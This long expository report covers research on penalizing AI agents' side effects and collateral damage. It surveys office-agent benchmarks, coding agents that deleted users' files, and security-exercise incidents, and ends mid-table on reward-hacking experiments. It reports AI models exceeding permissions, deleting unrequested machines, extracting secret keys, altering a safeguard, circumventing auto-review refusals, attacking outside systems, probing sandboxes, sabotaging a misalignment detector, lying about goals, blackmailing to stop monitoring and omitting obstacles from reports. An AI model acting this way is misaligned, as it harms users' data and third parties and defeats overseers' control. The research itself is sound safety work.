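| Trained with the harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 |
| Steered, w = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 |
| Steered, w = 1 | 11.9 | 95 |

Training for points raised violations to 62% above the level of random play. The penalty removed about nine tenths of that excess and reduced points by only 7%. Steering with w = 0.5 brought violations slightly lower but lost almost half of the points, and with w = 1 the agent scored no better than random play. For total harm, penalizing during training therefore gave a much better tradeoff. It let the agent learn other ways to score, whereas steering can only override choices the agent has already learned to make.

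Steering is more competitive when it targets one particular harm. Agents trained only for points scored 142 for deception. The training penalty reduced this to 98, and steering against deception with w = 0.5 reduced it to 79. Steering also lets a user change which harm is targeted without retraining, which took several hours per game.

But suppressing one harm may encourage another. Mujtaba and colleagues found that killing and physical harm tended to rise when deception and spying fell, and vice versa. They think this is because the games often offer a milder wrong as the alternative to a worse one. For example, a player who isn't allowed to lie to a guard might have to fight him.

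The classifiers used for steering also made mistakes, catching 89.6% of harmful actions on average. When a penalty relies on an imperfect detector, training can teach the agent to avoid detection instead of avoiding the harm. Steering doesn't teach the agent to do this, because the agent never learns from the classifier. For the same reason, steering leaves the link between harm and reward unchanged, and the agent will act as it did before if someone switches steering off.

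### Is doing nothing the right comparison?

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that none of the three parts of a general penalty (the baseline, the measure and the weight) has a satisfactory solution.

Their first objection is that doing nothing can be dangerous. If an agent driving on a motorway does nothing, it soon crashes. Krakovna and colleagues had already noted in their paper on relative reachability that a stepwise baseline would not penalize such an agent for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would spill it too. They suggested a better default, such as following the road, but defining one for every task is hard.

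Before Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that a baseline doesn't need to be safe. It should represent what would happen by default, so that the agent isn't held responsible for events it didn't cause. This argument is convincing for the sushi, which isn't part of the agent's task, but less so for the car, because the agent's task is to prevent the crash.

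The same paper qualifies its support for the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent has to go to the shop, and if it leaves the front door open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty that accounts for future effects penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no credit for closing it. If the baseline is instead what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the vase should still be whole, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

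Krakovna and colleagues therefore returned to the earlier baseline and recast the penalty as a bonus for leaving future tasks possible. After the current task, the program picks a random hypothetical task and calculates how many steps the agent would need to finish it, and how many a reference agent would need if it had done nothing until then. The bonus depends on the slower of the two. If the agent needs five steps and the reference agent three, the bonus is γ⁵, and if the agent needs only one step, it is γ³. The agent earns nothing extra for being better placed than the reference agent, so it has no reason to save the sushi for a future task. The researchers proved that in worlds without chance events, doing nothing always earns the largest possible bonus, which rules out interference.

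But the earlier baseline also brings back the problem of an agent that rescues a vase and then breaks it. Krakovna and colleagues addressed this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work might also outweigh the penalties for real side effects, that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent with a continuing reward has a reason to resist being switched off. They would prefer a baseline under which the agent preserves the consequences of finishing its task, such as the vase being whole, but reverses the effects of steps it took along the way, such as opening the door. A program with a map of what causes what could tell these apart for tasks with a definite goal, but they consider the problem open for other tasks.

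In a chaotic environment, an agent's every movement might change next month's weather. Any action would then lead to a world quite unlike the baseline, and the penalty couldn't distinguish a walk across the room from a disaster. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular histories. Walking across the room changes which days it rains but hardly changes the probability of a hurricane. When they wrote, they knew of no method that compared outcomes this way.

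### Harms that the measure misses

Lindner and colleagues also point out that the size of a side effect is a poor guide to its harm. They imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant, with a penalty on the total mass of waste. If one process releases 10 tonnes of oxygen and another releases 1 tonne of poison for the same output, the penalty favours the poison. Raising λ only strengthens this preference, until the plant shuts down. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, because that is also a change.

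Relative reachability and AUP are less crude than a count of tonnes, but they measure the agent's options, and other people's options may matter more. AUP can account for values if the designer chooses auxiliary goals that reflect them, such as keeping the river clean. That makes the penalty more accurate but removes the advantage that made it attractive, because the designer again has to know what to protect.

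A general penalty therefore covers harms nobody anticipated, but it also tends to penalize harmless and useful changes. A penalty on named harms avoids this problem but tends to miss any harm that its designers did not name or its classifier does not recognize. A trainer could combine a small general penalty with larger ones for known harms, although the general penalty would still discourage some useful work.

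### Too much penalty or too little

A weight has to satisfy two conditions. It must be high enough that the harm doesn't pay, and low enough that the task still does. If a harmful shortcut gains g points and causes a measured deviation of v, while the task as a whole earns T points and unavoidably causes a deviation of e, then

**g/v < λ < T/e**

In the vase example, g/v was 4.4. If the task were worth 10 points and required a change with a deviation of 0.3, such as breaking eggs, any weight between 4.4 and 33 would work. But if the measure gave the vase a deviation of only 0.05, the lower limit would rise to 40, above the upper limit of 33, and no weight would work. The agent would either break the vase or not cook, and the measure itself would have to be improved.

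Even when a suitable range of weights exists, Lindner and colleagues warn that it may be very small and hard to find safely. Designers often start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does something useful. Turner and colleagues thought this could reduce the risk of releasing an agent that is not cautious enough. Lindner and colleagues reply that a designer who lowers the weight in fixed steps might go directly from a weight that stops the agent from doing anything useful to one that makes it dangerous. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, the upper limit on the weight was at least predictable. They scaled the penalty so that ending the episode, which puts every auxiliary goal out of reach, incurred a penalty of exactly λ, the weight. Reaching the exit earned 1 point, so the agent never went there when λ was above 1.

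Feedback offers another way to set the weight. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe a system that adjusts λ while the agent is working. Several weaker models score each available action, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. After each step the program updates the weight:

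**new λ = old λ + step size × (harm observed − target rate)**

With a target of 15% and a step size of 0.1, a harmful step raises λ by 0.085 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. These changes cancel out when 15% of steps are harmful. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm can't exceed the target, even if the situations are chosen to be as difficult as possible, provided that the default action is harmless and every other action always has a nonzero penalty.

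They tested the system on MACHIAVELLI games with a language model as the player. The table gives averages from ten runs of one game, *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

| Setting | Steps with avoidable violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |

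At the 15% target, the penalty removed about two fifths of the violations with no apparent loss of reward. Stricter targets lowered reward. The highest weight reached in a run averaged 0.49 at the loosest target and 0.82 at the strictest. This modest difference in weight accompanied a large difference in behaviour, as Lindner and colleagues would have predicted.

The method answers the objection about finding the weight, but it can respond only to harm it observes. In these games, the same language model played and counted the violations, so any harm it failed to recognize would not have raised λ. The system also learns from harm only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for small lies in a game, but Overman and Bayati say it is less suitable for rare catastrophes, where even one failure is unacceptable.

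### Permission as a baseline for office agents

Research on language-model agents has mostly measured side effects without training against them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of the changes the user has authorized. A program records every change the agent makes. Apart from minor bookkeeping, any change that isn't on the list counts as collateral damage.

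Comparing the agent's changes with what the user allowed avoids several of the difficulties with general penalties. It doesn't matter whether doing nothing would be safe, and a large change is acceptable if the user asked for it. If the user asks the agent to cancel one meeting in a weekly series, cancelling that meeting carries no penalty, but cancelling the series is a violation. However, someone has to write the list for each task, and the count doesn't measure how serious the damage is. People also don't always agree on which changes are allowed. When three reviewers checked a sample of changes, they reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those, but they were divided on others.

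Across 11 models, 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of runs that completed the task included an unauthorized change. A reward for task completion alone would have fully reinforced the runs that completed the task with such a change. The rate of unauthorized changes ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two completed similar shares of the tasks. Newer models have since replaced many of the 11, so the spread between models is more informative than the exact rates.

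Much of the damage came from agents guessing what the user meant. In 45 of the tasks, the request was ambiguous, for example because two emails matched the user's description. The agents had instructions to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. On clear requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

Telling agents to confirm before making changes reduced the damage by 52% to 71% in the three models tested, but task completion fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. SafeLife and the text games showed a similar trade-off, but with a penalty instead of an instruction. Asking agents to preview their changes lowered task completion less, but clearly reduced the damage in only one of the three models.

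Developers can also block risky actions from outside the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that give each action only the permissions it needs, or that stop actions that are hard to reverse. Stopping hard-to-reverse actions is close to the idea behind the original reachability penalties. A common standard for connecting models to tools lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive, but the labels are only advisory. Like steering, guards prevent damage without changing what the agent has learned to do.

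Training might go further, but penalizing wrong guesses may not teach an agent what to do instead. In the same paper's training experiments, no version of the agent learned to ask when a new task had an ambiguous contact, and the researchers conclude that agents need positive examples of asking. A trainer who turned SABench's count into a penalty would also have to guard against an agent that asks about everything and changes nothing. Such an agent would cause no collateral damage, which is why the benchmark separately counts unnecessary questions.

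## Coding agents that destroy users' work

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, sometimes for hours with little supervision. Many of those commands can delete or overwrite someone's work, and harmless-sounding requests can lead the agent to use them. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI published with a new model for its coding agent, Codex, gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples. The system cards for successive models show what happened when OpenAI trained a widely used product to avoid this kind of harm.

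### Simulated users who get in the way

OpenAI noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made during the task. It did not explain why, but the training reward is a plausible cause. Suppose the agent has rewritten half of a file when the user changes the same file by hand. Restoring the version the agent remembers may be the quickest way to get the program working again, but it erases the user's edit. If nobody else changes the files during training, restoring an old version never destroys anyone's work, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

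OpenAI responded by adding a "user model" to reinforcement learning to imitate another person. It made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent earned reward for not reverting them. Ordinary training may have lacked such conflicts, and the reward made reverting less attractive when they arose. For example, if finishing a task earns 1 point and reverting the user's edits raises the chance of finishing from 80% to 90%, any bonus above 0.1 points for leaving the edits alone gives the agent more reward on average than reverting them. Tasks without a second person may still reinforce a general habit of restoring old versions, but the bonus doesn't have to outweigh the reward from those tasks, because they never reward the agent for overwriting a user's edits.

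OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions. In November 2025, GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex scored 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had trained with the simulated user, scored 0.75. If the score is the share of successful runs, failures fell from 34% to 25%. Some or all of the last 0.05 increase could have come from improvements other than the simulated user, because Codex-Max also had new training for very long tasks and the score had already risen by 0.04 between the two earlier models.

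### Undoing only its own work

An agent that never reverted anything would pass such a test but would be awkward to work with, because users often want an agent to undo a failed attempt by removing its own changes and nobody else's. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this at the end of long sessions, in workspaces that also contained simulated user work. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model was significantly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at removing only its own work in long sessions. It also did better than earlier versions on the destructive-action test.

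Unlike the earlier reward, this training distinguishes the rule "never revert" from the rule "never destroy the user's work." An agent that learns either rule leaves a simulated user's edits alone, but the two rules lead to different behavior when the task requires some reverting. Similarly, a maze agent that seeks the cheese and one that seeks the corner behave differently only when the cheese is away from the corner.

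The distinction did not fully carry over to real projects. When OpenAI replayed coding sessions from its own staff, GPT-5.5 was more likely than GPT-5.4 Thinking to act as though existing work was its own. It was also more likely to ignore limits on what code it could change, or to make changes when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this was minor, and the rate of severe misbehaviour was 0.01% for both models. Still, treating existing work as its own is very close to the problem the new training targeted. One possible explanation is that real projects contain files from earlier sessions, colleagues and other agents, which makes ownership harder to work out than in a training task.

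### Training in place of a cautionary prompt

OpenAI had tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to help them avoid overwriting users' work. For the GPT-5.6 family, released in July 2026, it tried to get the same protection from training alone while making the models more autonomous. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the flagship model, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 on avoiding overwrites, but the two tied on a combined measure that also requires completing a difficult task. The combined measure is more informative because an agent that does nothing scores perfectly on avoidance. If GPT-5.5 had the extra instructions and Sol did not, the tie suggests that training had largely replaced them.

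The test covers only changes and data that OpenAI deliberately inserts into a task. To look for other problems, the company took past coding sessions by its staff, stopped each one partway, and had Sol and GPT-5.5 each produce the next turn. Another model simulated the responses of outside tools, so the agents could not damage anything real. A monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 means misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

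Sol took grade 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when its staff used the model, though the absolute rates remained low. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three remote virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol could not find them where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It shut down programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Sol stopped when the user objected, and acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be gone.

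Practice with conflicting edits might not have prevented this, because nobody had changed a file during the task, there was nothing to revert, and the user had asked for a deletion. Sol wrongly extended that permission to machines the user had not named. OpenAI thinks coding agents generally misbehave because they are eager to finish and read their instructions as allowing anything not clearly forbidden. It suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributed to the increase. Instructions that stress persistence could make the problem worse.

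### The deletions of July 2026

Users soon reported larger losses. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, described three developers' complaints that Sol had gone beyond its assigned work and deleted local files or live data. One said the damage began after the agent had finished the task. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by Matt Shumer, an AI investor, that Sol had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory, which holds a user's own files. The deletion happened during a cleanup task, when a helper agent reportedly got a folder's location wrong.

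OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its coding agent, Codex, had deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions were most common when users gave Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox or auto-review. A sandbox restricts where the agent can make changes, and auto-review uses a second model to check risky commands. The agent would try to use a temporary folder as its home directory, then delete the real home directory by mistake. According to it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure*, OpenAI planned to update its system instructions for developers and give users stronger guidance on safer permissions.

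On Sottiaux's account, the harm was incidental. An agent that got a folder name wrong while cleaning up after itself would also cause damage that began after a task was finished, though such damage could look like pursued harm.

Rewarding an agent for leaving a user's edits alone does little to prevent it from deleting the user's files by accident. In a disposable training environment, the home directory may also contain nothing of value, so an agent can delete it and still receive full reward. Putting files there that a later step needs would make careless deletion lower the agent's reward. Better permissions can prevent damage sooner, but only for users who keep the protections on.

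### Did protection against one harm carry over?

GPT-5.6 Sol was about as good as its predecessor at protecting users' edits, yet it took more severe actions that users hadn't requested. The agents may have learned to protect edits without learning to avoid other harms. Sol also became more persistent, so the training may have made other harms less likely, but not by enough to offset its stronger tendency to keep going until it finished a task. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to train the same model with and without simulated edits, then test both on tasks such as deleting the right virtual machines.

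OpenAI's workplace tests show how uneven an agent's caution can be. The tests use realistic applications for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions. Every task can be completed safely. The table, from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), gives the rates of bad outcomes with and without a confirmation policy (instructions on when the agent must ask the user first).

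| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bad outcomes | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Destructive actions | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 14.1% | 4.3% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside messages | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

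Without the policy, Sol rarely destroyed anything but often spent money or made other transactions without permission. The tests for different harms may not be equally difficult, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Even so, an agent that rarely destroys things can clearly still cause other harms. The policy eliminated Sol's destructive actions and about four-fifths of its unauthorized transactions, which suggests that Sol could often recognize when to ask but did not ask by default.

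### GPT-6 Astra in unfamiliar situations

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did better than Sol on every harm in these tests when neither had the policy. OpenAI had changed much of the training, including the initial data and the grading during reinforcement learning, so the improvement can't be credited to any one change. It penalized cheating and unauthorized actions across many tasks, and taught general principles through a large and varied set of examples. Several tests give evidence about whether the training carried over to new situations.

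OpenAI wrote two of these tests after Astra's training had ended. In one, the auto-review system had just refused a command. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra never did. In the other, the agent met a barrier such as an access-denied message. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

A third test used extremely hard security exercises with a possible shortcut through computer systems outside the assigned target. Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of runs, while Astra made none and solved 1.3% of the exercises legitimately. This is better evidence of transfer than the destructive-action scores, because OpenAI had not built training tasks around this kind of shortcut. The result also concerns broad training against many unauthorized actions rather than a single harm. OpenAI cautions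 that the test used only two planted services and provides little evidence about other settings.

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found limits to the transfer. It gave Astra simulated security exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked simulated outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled it out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, UK AISI found Astra more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out these simulated attacks. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, so its behaviour against real targets could differ.

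OpenAI also repeated its replay of internal coding sessions, using 54,218 tasks. The monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses (about one task in 1,600) as grade 3 or higher, compared with 73 of Sol's (about one in 740). Minor flags also fell, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often. The severe cases OpenAI described were mostly failures to respect permissions. In one, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a service's secret key to read messages. In another, it altered a safeguard so it could release unreviewed code.

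Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned this, Astra still had about 57% fewer grade 3 flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved well only because it suspected a test, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

Progress after Astra was less clear. OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model sometimes continued without permission and did not report its actions accurately. Mint, relaying an interview in *The Wall Street Journal*, described a trade-off between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authorized scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6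 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more awareness of being tested, which makes the similar scores somewhat less reassuring.

### Recklessness in Claude models

Anthropic has studied a related problem, recklessness, in its Claude models. It defines recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A reckless agent may clearly foresee the damage but need not want it, so recklessness is a form of incidental harm. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

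The most serious cases came from security exercises in 2026. Anthropic reported four incidents in which its models broke into real systems at outside organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 harmed real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. The company ran these exercises without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

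In a separate incident during tests by UK AISI, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cybersecurity safeguards off, took the other two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

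Anthropic then built simulated tests to measure the behaviour in more models. An automated auditor creates each situation, simulates the outside world and tries to get the agent to misbehave. In one set of tests, the agent is given a security exercise that can't be solved within the permitted area, and Anthropic counts how often it does something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into another organization's system. Another set covers ordinary software, data and operations work that the agent can't complete without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. A third measures biased reasoning, in which the agent interprets evidence selectively to justify continuing. Another model grades this from 1 to 10, where 1 is best.

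| Model | Severe harm in security exercises | Attempts to leave the sandbox | Average biased-reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | – | – | 2.4 |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 4.0 |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 1.6 |

Mythos 5 was worse than Mythos Preview on the one measure they share, and the two later models were better than both. The auditor adapts to the agent, so the rates of harm are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test. In the security exercises, every model that did severe harm had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake, so these results are weaker evidence about real systems than the incidents are.

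AISTR's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* suggests that a more capable model may typically behave better but still cause worse damage when it fails, because people give it more autonomy and rely on it more. Averages can therefore miss this danger.

### What stopped the agents

Anthropic replayed parts of the incidents with altered evidence to find out what would have made the models stop. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In an unmodified replay, the model continued to act against the company's system in about 69% of runs. Adding a record showing that the business was years old left the rate almost unchanged at 67%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was reading rather than changing anything. A direct instruction that access was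 prohibited reduced the rate to zero.

By contrast, stronger hints that its surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

A single kind of counterexample may therefore not be enough. An agent like Opus 4.7 needs practice with targets within reach but off limits, while one like Mythos 5 needs practice with uncertain situations where it should assume the damage could be real. UK AISI's results for Astra also suggest that training should include unstated limits, since explicit ones already worked in almost every run.

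### Searching the training for a cause

Anthropic searched its training records for the source of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and found no single cause. A classifier flagged mild forms of this reasoning in 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% near the end. In the most common form, the model recognized a rule but decided that breaking it didn't matter because the tests would not check for it.

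Because the rate did not increase, Anthropic concluded that its training did not directly encourage the behaviour. This fits the earlier covariance argument, although an overall rate can hide differences between tasks. The mild forms also predicted later behaviour poorly. Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same rate late in training (2.6% and 2.5%), but Opus 4.6 did much worse in the biased-reasoning test.

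A narrower search found behavior closer to the incident in training tasks that used imitation websites and applications. Flaws in a few of them had made the intended solution unavailable, and Mythos 5 sometimes responded by guessing passwords, resetting other accounts or inventing data. It reasoned that this was acceptable because nothing was real. In one such task, it used a colleague's payment card without clear permission. The justification that nothing was real appeared in about 0.025% of its training episodes. Within the affected groups of tasks, it fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% during training. Anthropic has since repaired or removed many of the tasks.

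In those tasks, Mythos 5 was right that the websites were fake. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards this conclusion when they are unsure because much of their training takes place in simulations. Trainers can't easily break this correlation with counterexamples, since nobody should let an agent practise on real victims. But they can make destructive actions lose reward even in an obvious simulation, so that the agent gains nothing by deciding that its surroundings are fake.

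Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking was the main reason some models were more willing than others to break out of a sandbox, but it has not confirmed this. The search identified several conditions that could have contributed to the Mythos 5 incident but did not show that any of them caused it.

### Tasks where the agent should stop

The best evidence about training comes from a decision that Anthropic now regrets. It had built a few training tasks to teach appropriate limits. In one kind, the trainer makes an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle. The agent earns reward only if it accepts failure and doesn't try to get around the obstacle, so these tasks are counterexamples to the rule that persistence earns reward.

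Anthropic had little evidence that such tasks helped and worried that they made the model lazy, so it trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. The version without them was also trained with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. It did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so Anthropic released it.

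Later, the company took a copy of the model from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with a larger set of these tasks. It compared the result with the released model, which had started from the same copy.

| Version | Median biased-reasoning score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 6 | 5.2 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Trained with more of these tasks | 2 | 2.8 |

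Because the two versions share a starting point, this comparison is much cleaner than one between different models. However, it measures reasoning in simulated situations rather than damage to real systems, and the two versions may also have differed in the penalty for asking questions. Anthropic concluded that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour. It no longer thinks the tasks were a major cause of laziness.

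Laziness is still a reasonable concern, because an agent could learn to give up whenever a task becomes difficult. Suppose persistence raises the average reward by 0.1 on solvable tasks and lowers it by 1 on impossible ones. If the agent can't tell the two apart, the earlier break-even formula gives 0.1/(0.1 + 1), so training discourages persistence on all tasks once more than about 9% of them are impossible. If the obstacle that makes a task impossible is clearly visible, the agent can learn to stop there and keep trying elsewhere. Impossible tasks therefore need recognizable obstacles, and solvable tasks should include some difficulties that the agent ought to overcome.

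## Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment: safety data and changed instructions

Anthropic already had evidence that reward hacking can lead to other misconduct. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the company published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They let a language model learn to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, then tested it in situations where cheating brought no reward. After this training, the model would deceive people, sabotage work and cooperate with people who had harmful aims. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment, and Evans and colleagues had found it earlier in models trained to write insecure code.

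### From faked tests to sabotage

The tasks graded a program by running tests on it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at UK AISI. Their paper, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describes three ways to pass without solving the problem. The program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to anything, or add a file that changed the reported results to "passed".

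*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it very hard to get Claude to discover such hacks unaided. Anthropic's researchers therefore told the model about the hacks, either with hints in the prompt or by first training it on invented articles and papers that described them. In the one-choice model, training doesn't reinforce an act that the agent never tries, so without this help there might have been no cheating to study. The help makes the experiment less natural, although real training data could easily include articles about reward hacking.

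The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that when the researchers asked the model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment. When they asked about its goals, it reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then made up a harmless answer about wanting to help people, although nobody had trained or told it to deceive.

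Cheating on a test can be incidental harm, because the broken program is a by-product of getting a high score. Weakening the detection tool looks more like pursued harm, because it earned no reward. But it may have been a habit rather than a goal, as with the agents that collected useless keys.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the spread from cheating to other misconduct in an open model, Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong test cases, so an honest solution would fail. Within 24 training steps, the models that learned to cheat did so almost every time. Their other misconduct rose as they cheated more, but it did not rise in runs that never learned to cheat. In one test of misconduct, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a colleague so that the company would expand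 the AI's role.

### Why a rewarded cheat might widen

Based on the covariance argument, cheating could spread if a model cheats by using general features, such as those involved in deceiving whoever set the task. Each successful cheat strengthens those features, which can then affect the model's behaviour even in tasks that have no grader.

The model could instead learn something narrow, such as "exit before the tests run". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that a model could learn a narrow solution for the harmful behaviour studied if training included an extra penalty. But general misalignment fitted the training data better and was harder to disrupt. This resembles the earlier cases in which agents learned whichever goal was easier for the network.

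Anthropic attributes the link between cheating and other bad conduct to pre-training. Human writing associates the two, so a model may already connect them before reinforcement learning begins. If so, a developer can prevent cheating from leading to other bad conduct either by stopping the cheat from earning reward or by changing what the model associates with cheating.

### Remedies compared

The table compares five remedies. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for chat-based safety training and for inoculation prompting, which means permitting the bad behaviour during training. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) reports a separate experiment that tested a penalty.

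| Remedy | Result | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the loopholes | No cheating, and less misconduct elsewhere | Jose and Stastny |
| Penalize violations | Profitable violations in 0% of attempts, compared with 70.8% without the penalty | Shen |
| Safety training on chat-like prompts | No misconduct left in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it left in some agentic tests | Anthropic |
| More varied safety training | Effective | Anthropic |
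| Inoculation prompting | 75% to 90% less misconduct | Anthropic |

The penalty result concerns the rewarded violation itself, not whether it spreads to other tasks. Shen's agent, a small language model, did jobs using its own computation and requests to an outside service. Its instructions limited the number of requests, but nothing enforced the limit. Extra requests produced more useful work and so more reward. A violation counted as profitable if it earned more reward than any permitted strategy could.

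| | Before training | Trained on work alone | Trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with any violation | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Attempts with a profitable violation | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Work done under the limit | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Work done with a higher limit | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |

Under the limit, the penalized agent did less work than the other agent, but much of the difference came from requests the other agent had no permission to make. When the instructions allowed more requests, the penalized agent made more and did almost as much work as the other agent. It had learned to follow the limit rather than to avoid the service altogether.

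The penalized agent also did better at following a different kind of rule, which required it to update its evidence and approvals when requirements changed. In 32 new tasks testing this, it completed the work without a violation in 89.1% of attempts, compared with 53.1% for the agent trained on work alone. Adding the penalty after an agent had learned to break the rules was only partly effective. This fits the one-choice model, in which the penalty has a weak effect on a well-established habit.

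Shen's program recorded every violation. Real monitors miss some hacks, so Anthropic also needed remedies that would work when some cheating escaped notice.

### Safety training in the wrong setting

Anthropic's ordinary safety training used chat-like prompts. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chats, but much of the misconduct remained in agentic tasks, where it used tools and wrote code. If the model can tell the two settings apart, training on chats affects its agentic behaviour only through features the settings share.

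A developer could easily miss the difference between chats and agentic tasks. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of tests in both settings, and safety training reduces this to 0% in chats and 28% in agentic tasks. If 90% of the developer's tests are chats, the overall rate after training is only 2.8%.

Dubiński and colleagues reproduced the effect on a small scale by training GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful chat answers. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly. In half the tests, they added an instruction to format the answer like Python code.

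| Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers with the code format, GPT-4o | Same, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
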